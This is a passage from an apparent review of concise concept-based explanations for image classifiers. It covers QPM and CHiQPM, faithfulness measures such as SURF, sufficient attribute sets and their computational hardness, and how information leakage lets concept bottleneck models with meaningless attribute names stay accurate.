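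Some of the learned attributes matched features that people had annotated in the bird photographs, such as colours or a needle-shaped bill, but others matched none of the annotations. In a model of aircraft types, the researchers identified one attribute by hand as responding to four-engined planes.

### Choosing the five by optimisation

If classes have five attributes on average, some can have more, and weights of different sizes make classes hard to compare. *QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) gives every class exactly five attributes, each with a weight of 1.

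They choose the dictionary and assign it to the classes in a single calculation, called a quadratic program. Let s_d be 1 if attribute d enters the dictionary and 0 otherwise, and let w_cd be 1 if class c uses it and 0 otherwise. The program looks for the choices that maximise

Σ a_cd w_cd s_d − Σ r_de s_d s_e + Σ b_d s_d

The number a_cd is the correlation between attribute d and class c in the training images, so the first sum favours attributes that are good evidence for their classes. The number r_de measures how similar attributes d and e are, so the second sum discourages near-duplicates. The number b_d is higher for attributes that respond to a small area. The program must select exactly 50 attributes and assign exactly five to each class, and no two classes can have the same five.

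For example, suppose a model can keep two attributes for a single class. "Red crown", "red cap" and "striped wing" have correlations of 0.60, 0.58 and 0.40 with it. On correlation alone, the crown and the cap would win with 1.18. But they have a similarity of 0.9, and the second sum counts each pair twice, which subtracts 1.8. The crown and the wing have no similarity, so they keep their full 1.00 and win. (This leaves out the third sum.)

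Finding the exact optimum takes too long, so Norrenbrock and colleagues start with looser constraints and tighten them wherever a solution violates the original ones. They report that the result is within 1% of the optimum. The search usually takes under four hours for birds or cars and about eleven hours for ImageNet. They then retrain the network with the assignment fixed, as in *Take 5*.

Equal weights make the difference between two classes easy to state. In one QPM, "Rottweiler" and "Doberman" share four of their five attributes and differ only in the one for the head. A reader can predict that the model will be prone to confuse the two breeds when the head is out of view, and it did misclassify such a photograph of a Doberman as a Rottweiler. Predicting errors this way requires each attribute to have one clear meaning. QPM does not guarantee this, so Norrenbrock and colleagues later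 split its attributes in MonoQPM.

Class pairs that differ in a single attribute are fairly rare in QPM. *CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) adds a constraint that produces more of them. It finds the pairs of classes that are most similar in the original network and requires the new model to have at least that many pairs that share four of their five attributes. At the paper's usual setting, each class has one such partner on average.

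This creates a problem in training. When two classes share four attributes, only the fifth can separate them, and on birds the ordinary training loss pushed that attribute roughly 4,000 times as hard as the shared ones. An attribute for a red eye would then start responding to anything typical of its species. Norrenbrock and colleagues counter this with a second loss for each training image:

−(average activation of the true class's attributes − average activation of all other attributes) / largest activation

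The new loss pushes all five attributes of the true class up equally and all the others down. The method also sets negative activations to zero, so that an attribute can be completely inactive. On birds, the loss reduced the share of active attributes from 39.9% to 22.3% (from about 20 of the 50 to about 11) without lowering accuracy. An L1 penalty like FLINT's reduced the share only to 31.3% before accuracy began to fall.

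CHiQPM can also present its attributes from most to least strongly activated. In a small version with three attributes per class, a photograph of a bronzed cowbird strongly activated two attributes shared by several black birds. The third, for a red eye, was almost inactive because the eye in the photograph was pale. The model therefore output the whole group of black birds instead of a single one, and a reader can see that the red eye was the missing evidence.

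These groups become large when the user demands more certainty. If the output must contain the true bird species 88% of the time, CHiQPM outputs 1.22 species on average, compared with 1.16 for a standard method that provides no such explanation. At 95%, the averages are 9.05 and 2.41.

The accuracies below (in %) come from the comparison in *CHiQPM*, for which Norrenbrock and colleagues used the same type of network throughout:

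| Model | Birds | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 86.6 | 92.1 | 76.1 |
| Elastic net, five attributes per class, no retraining | 78.0 | 86.8 | 58.0 |
| Take 5 | 84.5 | 91.1 | 72.7 |
| QPM | 85.1 | 91.8 | 74.2 |
| CHiQPM | 85.3 | 91.9 | 75.3 |

On ImageNet, retraining the attributes instead of keeping them frozen adds 14.7 points, even though the dictionary shrinks from 1,627 attributes to 50. QPM and CHiQPM together add another 2.6 points.

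### What each method limits

| Method | Weights per class | Attributes per photograph | Dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLINT | No limit | Penalty, but no fixed maximum | 24 to 36 in the main experiments |
| Elastic net alone | Penalty, leaving about 20 to 30 on ImageNet | No limit | No direct limit |
| TopK selection | Penalty | Exactly k | Chosen by the designer, 3,000 on ImageNet |
| Take 5 | Five on average | No separate limit | 50 |
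| QPM | Exactly five | No separate limit | 50 |
| CHiQPM | Exactly five | Penalty, leaving about 11 on birds | 50 |

QPM has only 50 attributes in total, so no photograph can activate more than 50. The elastic net alone sets no comparable limit, especially as Wong and colleagues standardise each attribute to have an average of zero, which leaves hardly any attribute inactive.

Which limit matters depends on the reader's task. For someone checking one ImageNet decision, the predicted class's score depends on five attributes in QPM and up to 42 in the TopK model, since the class may have no weight for some of them. An auditor who wants to know what every attribute means must study 50 in QPM and 3,000 in the TopK model, a much wider gap.

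## How much of the decision a short list preserves

QPM's five attributes are all the evidence its last layer uses for a class, but most short lists leave some evidence out. Such a list can be judged by three different standards. The first is whether the explaining model predicts the same class as the classifier. The second is whether the listed attributes lead to that class by themselves, with all the others set to zero. The third is whether the class is guaranteed to stay the same as long as the listed attributes keep their values, even if the others vary within a stated range.

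In the jay example, a list with only the wing patch on it reproduces the decision without guaranteeing it. The jay's seven contributions were the blue wing patch (4.0), pink body (2.0), hooked bill (−1.0), white rump (0.5), black moustache (0.3), streaked crown (0.1) and broad wings (0.1). Suppose that "magpie" now has a fixed score of 3.65 instead of 5.5. All seven contributions together give "jay" 6.0, so the explaining model picks the right class. With the other six attributes set to zero, the wing patch alone also wins, by 4.0 to 3.65. But if the hooked bill returns while the other five stay at zero, "jay" drops to 3.0 and loses.

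### The same class as the classifier

Fidelity measures only whether the two models agree. Parekh and colleagues compared the fidelity of FLINT's interpreter with that of LIME and VIBI, the two methods that select patches of the image. These are averages over four runs:

| Images | LIME | VIBI | FLINT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.6% | 96.6% | 98.7% |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 67.3% | 88.4% | 91.5% |
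| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 31.5% | 65.5% | 93.2% |
| Sketches (QuickDraw) | 76.3% | 78.6% | 90.8% |

The gap on CIFAR-10 is very large, but Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. LIME and VIBI treat the classifier as a black box, while FLINT's interpreter uses the outputs of the classifier's later hidden layers, which come after most of the processing needed to recognise the object. FLINT also trains the classifier and the interpreter together, so the shared layers can adapt to suit the interpreter. Joint training may not matter much, since Parekh and colleagues also report high fidelity when they fitted an interpreter to an already trained classifier.

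The 93.2% fidelity was measured for the whole interpreter, which adds up contributions from all 36 attributes in its dictionary. The explanations in the FLINT paper show only the top three, and the fidelity figure does not measure how often those three alone would lead to the same class.

On the other 6.8% of CIFAR-10 images, the interpreter's list supports a class that the classifier did not choose. Parekh and colleagues suggest treating such a conflict as a possible reason to doubt the prediction, which seems sensible. They do not guarantee complete faithfulness even where the two models agree.

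### Adding up the explanation

Comparing the scores of all the classes is a stronger test than checking agreement on the class alone. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026), propose such a test for post-hoc methods that discover their own attributes. They argue that simplifying a model for human readers inevitably makes the explanation less faithful. This fairly describes the methods they study, but it is slightly too strong as a general claim, because dropping an attribute that contributes nothing does not make an explanation less faithful.

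Any test of this kind needs a surrogate, a function that turns the explanation back into class scores. Kumar and Ahuja mainly argue that the choice of surrogate can hide what the simplification lost. The test introduced with a method called ICE converts the attribute activations back into hidden values and runs the classifier's own last layer on them. The test for another method, ConceptSHAP, trains an extra network for this conversion, which had about a million weights in Kumar and Ahuja's experiment. No reader could do either calculation. Neither test uses the importance scores, although the explanation shows them to the reader.

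Kumar and Ahuja's own measure, SURF, uses the plainest surrogate available, which is the sum of contributions that a reader of the list would make, with the importance scores as weights. SURF then measures the average absolute error in the class scores and, separately, the distance between the two sets of probabilities:

distance = ½ × Σ |p꜀ − p̂꜀|

Here p꜀ is the classifier's probability for class c and p̂꜀ is the surrogate's. The distance runs from 0 to 1. If the classifier gives "jay" 0.95 and "magpie" 0.05, while the surrogate gives them 0.55 and 0.45, the distance is 0.4. This is a full match under fidelity because both rank "jay" first, but someone who relied on the surrogate would think the classifier barely preferred "jay".

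Kumar and Ahuja tested the measures on explanations whose quality they knew in advance. The first was perfect because it consisted of the classifier's own last-layer weights, split into directions and importance scores. They then replaced the importance scores with random numbers to make a second explanation, and replaced both the scores and the directions to make a third. The second explanation scored perfectly on ICE's test. ConceptSHAP's original test found agreement on 9% of images for the perfect explanation and 97.6% for the completely random one. SURF's distance was 0 for the perfect explanation, 0.862 for the one with random importance scores, and 0.883 for the completely random one.

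SURF had an advantage here because the perfect explanation has exactly the additive form that SURF uses. The result for plain agreement is more informative, because SURF's surrogate still picked the classifier's class on 97.5% of images when the importance scores were random. An explanation can evidently misstate how much every attribute matters and still have nearly the same fidelity.

Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven published methods on a classifier for Caltech-101, a collection of photographs of objects. Each method found five attributes per class.

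| Method | Same top class | Distance between probabilities | Rank correlation of class scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 | 0.366 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 | 0.149 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 | 0.145 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 | 0.093 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 | 0.068 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 | 0.005 |
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 | 0.002 |

Four of the methods agree with the classifier about 99% of the time, yet their distances range from 0.195 to 0.628. Scale could explain some of this. If a method's importance scores are all too small by the same factor, the probabilities come out too even although the attributes are in the right proportion. Rank correlation ignores scale, and it is low as well. But it gives equal weight to the order of dozens of classes that were never close to winning, which matters little to someone who wants to know why the bird was classified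 as a jay and not a magpie. The benchmark is good evidence that these lists misrepresent the full set of scores, but weaker evidence that they mislead a reader about the winner and its nearest rival.

Kumar and Ahuja offer two explanations for the poor results. First, most of the methods discover a class's attributes only from images of that class, so the attributes work poorly on other images. Second, ICE, MCD and HU-MCD account for the full score only by including a remainder that nobody can show to a user.

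Longer lists did not reliably give better results. As the number of attributes grew, CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE improved only slightly or got worse on at least one of SURF's two measures. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off, and Kumar and Ahuja suggest that point as a natural place to stop adding attributes. These two methods define an attribute as a group of directions rather than a single one, so five of their attributes can include more directions than five of another method's.

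SURF works only for the last layer, where the classifier itself computes a sum. It also adds up every attribute the method found, so it does not test what happens when a reader sees only part of the list. The sufficient set is the right tool for that.

### Sets that settle the decision

A set of attributes is sufficient if fixing them at their observed values keeps the decision the same for all values of the other attributes within a stated range. For the jay, each unfixed contribution can lie anywhere between zero and its observed value. In the worst case, the unfixed positive contributions are all zero and the hooked bill contributes its full −1.0. A set is sufficient if the score for "jay" still exceeds 3.65 in that case.

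| Fixed attributes | Lowest possible score for "jay" | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| {1} | 4.0 − 1.0 = 3.0 | No |
| {1, 2} | 6.0 − 1.0 = 5.0 | Yes |
| {1, 4} | 4.5 − 1.0 = 3.5 | No |
| {1, 4, 5} | 4.8 − 1.0 = 3.8 | Yes |
| {1, 4, 6} | 4.6 − 1.0 = 3.6 | No |
| {1, 4, 6, 7} | 4.7 − 1.0 = 3.7 | Yes |

The smallest sufficient set is {1, 2}, the wing patch and the pink body. But {1, 4, 5} and {1, 4, 6, 7} are also irreducible, meaning that removing any attribute from either set destroys the guarantee. Papers use "minimal" to mean either smallest or irreducible, so readers need to check which one a paper means. An irreducible set can be much longer than the smallest one, and here {1, 4, 6, 7} is twice as long as {1, 2}.

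None of these sets includes the hooked bill. Fixing it at −1.0 cannot help "jay", because that is its worst possible value for "jay". A sufficient set therefore shows what was enough for the decision but omits the evidence against it. The relative-threshold count at 0.2 and the coverage count both include the bill.

The result also depends on what the unfixed attributes may do. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, distinguish three versions:

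- Baseline sufficiency sets the other inputs to fixed values, such as zero. The wing patch alone passes.
- Robust sufficiency requires the same class for every value in a range. The wing patch alone fails, as the table shows.
- Probabilistic sufficiency draws the other values at random and requires the same class with at least a given probability. If each unfixed contribution is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and its observed value, independently of the rest, the wing patch alone keeps the decision about 99% of the time.

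Adding an attribute to a probabilistically sufficient set can make it insufficient. Fixing the hooked bill as well as the wing patch lowers the chance of keeping the decision from about 99% to about 92%, because the bill now always counts in full. If the required probability is 95%, {1} is sufficient but {1, 3} is not.

### How hard the smallest set is to find

For the jay, finding the smallest set requires no search. Fixing the wing patch raises the worst-case score by 4.0, fixing the body raises it by 2.0, and fixing the bill doesn't change it. Adding the attributes with the largest gains first, until the score passes 3.65, gives {1, 2}. This works because the contributions add up without interacting and there is only one rival. With 200 bird species, the set must rule out 199 rivals at once, and the attribute that helps most against one may not help against another.

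In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) studied classifiers with yes-or-no inputs and two possible outputs. A computer can find the smallest sufficient set for a linear model in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably as inputs are added. For a network with hidden layers, even checking one proposed set is hard. If a network has 20 inputs and the set fixes two of them, the other 18 have 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible settings, and any one of them might change the class. No known method avoids such a search in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Finding the smallest set is harder still, because it adds a search over sets to the search over settings.

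Barceló and colleagues propose this difficulty as a way to formalize the common belief that linear models are easier to interpret than deep ones. They do not claim that it is the right definition of interpretability, and there is reason for caution because they also show that finding the smallest set is hard for a class of models that includes decision trees, which people usually regard as easy to read.

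Bassan and colleagues prove that even getting close to the smallest set is hard. For baseline and probabilistic sufficiency, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a set within n^0.9 times the smallest size, where n is the number of inputs, unless P = NP, which would make a large family of problems believed to be hard easy. Returning all n inputs is already within n times the smallest size, so the guarantee they rule out would be hardly better than no explanation. They also prove that finding the smallest set remains hard under baseline sufficiency, where a check takes a single run of the network, so the difficulty does not come only from checking every setting.

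The obvious fallback is an irreducible set. A computer can find one by starting with all the attributes and dropping each one that isn't needed, provided that sufficiency is quick to check and adding attributes to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. Probabilistic sufficiency fails the second condition, as in the hooked bill example. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) proves that for a neural network, with values drawn from a finite dataset, no polynomial-time method finds an irreducible probabilistic set for a single input unless P = NP. The same theorem does give polynomial-time methods for global sets, which describe the model's behaviour over many inputs.

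All these results concern the worst case, so a method may still find short sets for particular networks, as Bassan and colleagues acknowledge. But the results mean that when a practical method for deep networks returns a set of five attributes, there is usually no proof that four would have been too few.

### Training a network to name its own sufficient set

Bassan and colleagues avoid the search by training the classifier to point out a sufficient set itself. Their units are pixels or words, not attributes of the kind a person would name. For images, each training step works as follows:

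1. The network predicts a class and also gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1. The pixels that score at least 0.5 form the set.
2. The computer keeps those pixels, changes the others, and runs the network again on the altered image.
3. The loss adds three penalties, for a wrong class in the first run, for a different class in the second run, and for the sum of the pixels' numbers. Without the last one, the network could simply select the whole image.

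Step 2 changes the other pixels differently for each kind of sufficiency. For the robust kind, the computer searches for the small changes most likely to alter the prediction, moving each pixel by at most 0.12. The next table compares the result with three post-hoc methods. Each cell gives the average share of the image in the set, followed by the share of images for which the prediction stayed the same under this search's changes.

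| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Time per ImageNet image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to name its set | 1.4%, 99.3% | 13.0%, 90.4% | 0.46%, 80.9% | about 0.0001 s |
| Anchors | 9.0%, 97.5% | 20.9%, 86.5% | 20.3%, 88.9% | 119 s |
| SIS | 2.4%, 98.1% | 0.9%, 84.6% | 0.15%, 77.3% | 262 s |
| Gradient search | 40.4%, 97.6% | 60.7%, 92.4% | 79.0%, 90.9% | 267 s |

The clearest gain is speed, since the set comes with the prediction. The set sizes are harder to compare because the post-hoc methods explain ordinary classifiers, while the new method explains classifiers trained against the same kind of attack used in the test. On ImageNet its sets are tiny, but about one in five failed the test. Even the sets that passed have no strict guarantee, because the attack may have missed a counterexample. The training also lowered accuracy by 4.7% on ImageNet and 1.96% on CIFAR-10, but raised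 it by 0.15% on MNIST.

In a second experiment on MNIST, the size of the sets depended heavily on the definition. They took up 1.4% of the image with the attack, 0.65% when the other pixels took random values, and 23.7% when the other pixels all became zero. The worst-case test needed fewer pixels than the zero baseline because a change of 0.12 leaves most of a digit's strokes visible, while zeroing the pixels erases them. The jay's range included zero, so every set that passed the robust test also passed the baseline test, but this doesn't follow when the range is narrow. Anchors' sets kept the class under the attack on 97.5% of the digits, but on only 16.1% when the other pixels became zero.

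Text needed longer sets. On film reviews, the network selected 29% of the words when a neutral marker replaced the rest, and the prediction held in 98.1% of cases. When random words replaced the rest, it selected 49.7% and the prediction held in 95.7%. Anchors selected only about 1% of the words, but the prediction held in only 39.6% of cases with the neutral marker.

The 49.7% figure may reflect the training more than the reviews. Bassan and colleagues found on MNIST that when the penalty on size is very weak, the sets stay at 50% of the input because the part of the network that selects pixels hardly changes from its random starting point. Training with a stronger penalty might have shown that fewer words were enough.

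### Sufficient sets of named attributes

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, look for sufficient sets of named attributes, such as "harbour" and "forest". An abductive explanation is an irreducible set of attributes that keeps the prediction the same when all the others are erased. A contrastive explanation is an irreducible set whose erasure changes the prediction.

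Every contrastive set shares at least one attribute with every irreducible sufficient set, since otherwise a sufficient set would remain intact and the decision would not change. For the jay, the contrastive sets are {1}, {2, 4}, {2, 5, 6} and {2, 5, 7}. Setting the pink body and the white rump to zero, for instance, lowers the "jay" score from 6.0 to 3.5, below another class's 3.65. One of Canizales and colleagues' search methods uses this overlap to find both kinds of set together.

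The method erases attributes from the classifier's hidden values, because erasing them from the photograph would mean repainting it. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, supplies a direction for each word in a vocabulary of 150 to 300 words. A linear map carries the hidden values into CLIP's space, where the method removes the directions of the attributes to be erased, and a second map carries the result back to the classifier's last layer. The simplest of the three ways of erasing makes the smallest change that sets the erased attributes to zero and keeps the others at their original strength.

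Erasing an attribute may not remove it completely. In one check, a separate detector measured the strength of "wheels" at 0.92 before it was erased and 0.79 after. Erasing the unrelated attribute "ears" lowered the "wheels" reading to 0.84. In other checks, the erased attribute's strength fell much further. Where traces of erased attributes remain, they may contribute to a decision for which a single attribute seems sufficient.

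To confirm that two of 300 attributes are sufficient, a computer would have to try all 2²⁹⁸ combinations of the rest, which is impossible. Canizales and colleagues reduce this to one run of the last layer by assuming that restoring an erased attribute never turns the prediction away from the original class. Under that assumption, it is enough to erase every attribute outside the set and check whether the prediction stays the same. The hooked bill violates the assumption, because restoring it changes the prediction from "jay" to another class.

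They tested the assumption by restoring up to ten random attributes, one at a time, to sets that had passed the check. The prediction stayed the same between 52.5% and 99.1% of the time, depending on the model and the group of images. They conclude that the property holds for the great majority of such combinations, but 52.5% is only slightly more than half. Their abductive explanations are best read as sets of attributes that reproduce a prediction by themselves, and the guarantee is only approximate. They prove that the definition of contrastive explanations doesn't need the assumption.

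The experiments used three kinds of classifier and two datasets, one of animals and vehicles and one of satellite images. Canizales and colleagues grouped images by the classifier's result, such as correctly recognising deer or mistaking a lake for pasture. Sets of one or two attributes applied to more images in a group than sets of three or more. In the four groups they discuss most fully, five or fewer sets were enough to give every image at least one explanation, using the erasing method that worked best for each group. These sets included "harbour" alone for "ship" and "forest" alone for "deer".

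These lengths are not a reliable estimate of how many attributes a typical decision needs. A longer set counts as shared only if it matches exactly from one image to another, which favours short sets. One of the three search methods was limited to sets of at most two attributes. Canizales and colleagues also excluded images that their full vocabulary could not explain, and these are likely to include decisions that depend on something missing from the vocabulary.

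A single image can also have many short lists. For correctly recognised cars, one combination of methods found an average of 548 abductive explanations per image, and for lakes mistaken for pasture it found more than 10,000. Someone therefore has to choose which explanation to show a user. Canizales and colleagues prefer those that apply to the most images. That makes sense for auditing a model, but the explanation that best fits an unusual photograph may apply to few others.

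Some of the common sets also look wrong. "Fairy" and "coal" each appeared alone as a sufficient set for satellite images of crops, and one set for ships combined "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea". The classifier may be relying on irrelevant evidence, or the maps to and from CLIP may have matched its hidden values to the wrong words. Canizales and colleagues raise the second possibility for the classifier with the most implausible sets.

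Computing time depends on both the search and the erasure method. A search limited to two attributes needs at most 45,150 checks per image for a vocabulary of 300, and it was fast with all three erasure methods. The search that uses the link between the two kinds of explanation was faster with two of them but by far the slowest with the third, LEACE, which has to repeat slow calculations for each combination of attributes. Canizales and colleagues allowed ten hours per run, and with LEACE that search found contrastive explanations in the four main groups but no abductive ones.

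## What conciseness costs in accuracy, and how leakage hides the cost

A classifier that decides on five attributes has less evidence than an unrestricted one, so it should make more mistakes. To measure the drop in accuracy, De Santis and colleagues compared their own concept bottleneck model, M-CBM, with Label-free CBM and with DN-CBM, which takes its attributes from CLIP. They compared the models at the same NCC, the average number of attributes needed to cover 95% of the total contribution. The first number in each cell is the accuracy (in %) at an NCC of 5, and the second is the average accuracy over NCCs of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30.

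| Model | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted network | 76.67 | 79.37 | 76.15 |
| M-CBM | 73.70, 74.18 | 72.75, 75.51 | 72.18, 73.64 |
| Label-free CBM | 58.08, 71.09 | 61.44, 67.55 | 62.20, 69.08 |
| DN-CBM | 48.12, 66.19 | 43.92, 56.08 | 60.23, 69.98 |

At an NCC of 5, M-CBM loses 3.0 points of accuracy on birds, 4.0 on ImageNet and 6.6 on skin lesions. Some kinds of lesion are much more common than others, and weighting all seven equally reduces the loss to 5.2 points. Label-free CBM loses between 14 and 19 points with equally short lists, so the loss depends heavily on which attributes are available to the model. DN-CBM's results are harder to interpret because it works only with CLIP's own network, which may suit these tasks less well.

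Short attribute lists explain only part of M-CBM's accuracy loss. The ImageNet average includes the result at an NCC of 5, so the five settings with longer lists must average about 73.9%. Longer lists therefore recover about 1.8 of the 4.0 lost points. The other 2.2 points seem to be lost because every decision must pass through named attributes, even when it can use up to 30 of them.

The accuracy loss also depends on how conciseness is measured. At an NEC of 5, which limits the average number of weights per class, M-CBM is 72.54% accurate on birds, 71.23% on ImageNet and 69.38% on skin lesions. These accuracies are about one point lower than at an NCC of 5 on birds and ImageNet, but 3.4 points lower on lesions. With only seven classes, the lesion model loses the largest share of its dictionary under the NEC limit, keeping 29 attributes instead of 47.

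### How M-CBM finds its attributes

A language model that lists attributes for a class may suggest some that no network could learn from the photographs. For skin lesions, De Santis and colleagues found suggestions such as "warm to the touch" and "medical report". M-CBM starts instead from what the unrestricted network already detects:

1. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds its input from a few active features at a time, breaks the hidden values down into features. On ImageNet, an average image activated about 39 of them. The researchers discard features that are almost never active.
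2. GPT-4.1, a 2025 language model that accepts images, names each feature. It receives ten images that activate the feature strongly, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that do not activate it. The instructions forbid class names. The researchers then merge features whose names mean nearly the same thing.
3. GPT-4.1 marks each named attribute as present or absent in up to 1,000 images, about half of which activate the feature.
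4. A new layer learns to predict these labels from the network's hidden values. A final layer with few non-zero weights then learns to predict the class from the new layer's scores.

Steps 3 and 4 are needed because a name is only a guess about what a feature detects. Training on the labels ties each score to its name, but only as far as the labels are accurate. GPT-4.1's labels for birds matched human labels 69.46% of the time when it judged 25 photographs at once, as in step 3. Judging them one at a time raised this to 74.00%, but would have raised the cost of labelling ImageNet from $370 to $9,250. The human labels contain many errors, so these figures probably understate the accuracy of GPT-4.1's labels.

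Accuracy at a fixed length depends strongly on which model names the features. When De Santis and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with an open model, InternVL3.5, accuracy on ImageNet at an NCC of 5 fell from 72.18% to 56.76%. InternVL3.5 gave many features similar, generic names, so more of them merged, and the dictionary shrank from 2,648 attributes to 1,768. Keeping the list this short therefore lowered ImageNet accuracy by 4 points with GPT-4.1 and 19 with InternVL3.5.

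### Keeping the unrestricted classifier

FLINT avoids losing accuracy by using an unrestricted predictor to make the decision and training a concise interpreter alongside it. Parekh and colleagues compared the predictor and the interpreter with the same kind of predictor trained only for accuracy, and with SENN, which uses a single model to decide and explain. The figures are percentages averaged over four runs.

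| Images | Trained for accuracy alone | FLINT's predictor | FLINT's interpreter | SENN | Predictor and interpreter disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.9 | 98.9 | 98.3 | 98.4 | 1.3 |
| Clothing | 90.4 | 90.5 | 86.8 | 84.2 | 8.5 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 84.7 | 84.5 | 84.0 | 77.8 | 6.8 |
| Sketches | 85.3 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 85.5 | 9.2 |

FLINT's predictor is about as accurate as the one trained for accuracy alone, so its decisions are about as good for the people they affect. The people who read the explanations are worse off, because the interpreter's attributes sometimes support a different class from the one the predictor chose. This happens most often on the sketches, where the interpreter and the predictor disagree on 9.2% of images although they are almost equally accurate.

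If the interpreter made the decisions instead, as Parekh and colleagues suggest for users who put faithfulness first, there would be no disagreement. Accuracy would fall by 3.6 points on clothing and by less than one point on the digits and small photographs, with no loss on the sketches.

These figures do not measure how much accuracy a fixed-length list loses, because the interpreter adds up all the attributes in its dictionary, not just the few shown to a reader.

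### Why meaningless attributes can preserve accuracy

Information leakage can also make a concept bottleneck model seem to need only a few attributes to be accurate. Leakage occurs when attribute scores carry class information beyond what the attributes' names describe. For example, the score for "blue wing patch" might be slightly higher for any bird shaped like a jay, whether or not its wing is visible. The classifier can use this difference, but someone who reads "blue wing patch" learns nothing about the shape.

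Srivastava and colleagues prove that a model can keep its accuracy even if its attributes mean nothing at all. They consider a network with d hidden values and replace its attributes with k random ones. Each random attribute adds up all the hidden values, using weights drawn at random. A new final layer then tries to reproduce a class score that the original final layer computed directly from the hidden values. With the best possible weights, the average squared error is at most

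λ × (1 − k/d) × ‖w‖² if k is less than d, and 0 if k is at least d.

Here λ is the variance of the hidden values in the direction in which they vary most, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights that the original layer used for that score. Neither depends on k, so the limit on the error falls in proportion to 1 − k/d. For a network with 512 hidden values:

| Random attributes (k) | 1 − k/512 | Limit on the error |
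|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.75 | Three quarters of λ‖w‖² |
| 256 | 0.50 | Half of λ‖w‖² |
| 512 | 0 | No error |

A network with two hidden values shows why the error disappears. Suppose the values for one photograph are 3 and 1, and the original score is twice the first minus the second, which is 5. One random attribute, A, is the first value plus twice the second, which is 5. Another, B, is the first value minus the second, which is 2. The new layer can compute (A + 5B)/3 = (5 + 10)/3 = 5, and the same formula gives the original score for any other photograph. The names given to A and B, such as "red crown" and "teapot", have no effect on the decisions.

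With fewer attributes (k) than hidden values (d), the new layer cannot recover everything. On average, k random attributes capture a fraction k/d of the squared length of the original weights, and the error comes from the rest.

Large dictionaries are therefore risky. M-CBM uses 2,648 attributes for ImageNet, more than the 2,048 hidden values of its network, so as many random attributes could reproduce every original class score exactly if the final layer could use them all. A final layer with few weights cannot use them all, so Srivastava and colleagues recommend comparing models at a low NEC. On CIFAR-10, they found that random attributes gave nearly the best possible accuracy at a high NEC but became much less accurate as the NEC fell.

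However, random attributes are sometimes still useful at a low NEC. The next table gives accuracies (in %) at an NEC of 5 for ordinary image classifiers and CLIP.

| Images and network | Random attributes | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ordinary network | 68.91 | 53.51 | 75.79 |
| ImageNet, ordinary network | 41.49 | 60.30 | 73.15 |
| Birds, CLIP | 25.37 | 31.35 | 60.38 |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.04 | 52.88 | 59.74 |

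On birds with the ordinary network, 512 random attributes beat Label-free CBM by 15 points, although an average species used only five of them and guessing would be right 0.5% of the time. The theorem does not predict this result, because its limit for five fixed random attributes is 1 − 5/512, or 0.99, which allows almost the largest error possible. But the limit applies to errors in the class scores, and a classifier can choose the right class with inaccurate scores. The final layer could also choose the five most useful of the 512 attributes for each species. This is probably easier in a network whose hidden values already separate the species well, which would explain why random attributes did so much worse with CLIP.

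### The "bird pizza" test

VLG-CBM's accuracy on birds is 75.79%, less than one point below the 76.67% that De Santis and colleagues report for their unrestricted network, so using only five attributes per species seems to reduce accuracy very little. Srivastava and colleagues also tested whether these short lists were complete by keeping only the five largest weights for each species. This changed 0.12% of VLG-CBM's decisions, compared with 49.21% for a Label-free CBM with no limit on its NEC.

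De Santis and colleagues tested whether the names of VLG-CBM's attributes mattered. They replaced each name with "bird" and a random word, such as "bird pizza", and retrained the model. On the same bird photographs, the retrained model came close to the unrestricted network's accuracy at an NCC of only about 1.5, so one or two nonsense attributes were enough to explain most decisions.

The cause is the way VLG-CBM labels its training images. A language model first proposes attributes for each class. An object detector then searches for each attribute, but only in images of the class it was proposed for. If "bird pizza" is proposed for the jay, the detector may report finding it in some photographs of jays. Photographs of every other species are labelled "absent" because the detector never checks them for it. The easiest way for the network to predict these labels is to recognise jays, so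 "bird pizza" comes to mean "jay".

Sensible names do not prevent this. Suppose the language model lists "red crown" for a woodpecker but omits it for a finch that also has one. The training labels then mark the finch as having no red crown, so the network learns to detect woodpeckers instead of crowns. The explanation "red crown" looks reasonable for a woodpecker, so a reader is unlikely to notice the problem.

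The remedy is class-agnostic annotation, which looks for every attribute in the images of every class. When De Santis and colleagues changed VLG-CBM in this way, accuracy fell substantially with both real and random names, and shorter lists again lowered it. At an NCC of 5, the model with real names was 69.12% accurate, 4.6 points below M-CBM. Real names now did slightly better than random ones, but only when the lists were short. De Santis and colleagues estimate that labelling ImageNet this way would take about 300 days on one graphics processor.

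M-CBM avoids the worst of the problem by drawing the images for each attribute from many classes. In the same test on birds, it was clearly more accurate with real names than with random words at NCCs of 3 to 5, but the difference disappeared from an NCC of about 10 upwards. Its 74.18% accuracy on birds is an average over six NCCs, five of which are 10 or more, so random words would have done about as well in most of the settings averaged.

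Two other results from De Santis and colleagues suggest leakage in longer lists. Label-free CBM was 15.6 points less accurate than M-CBM on birds at an NCC of 5, but only about 0.6 points less accurate on average at the five longer settings. The gap should have stayed larger if attribute quality mattered much at those lengths.

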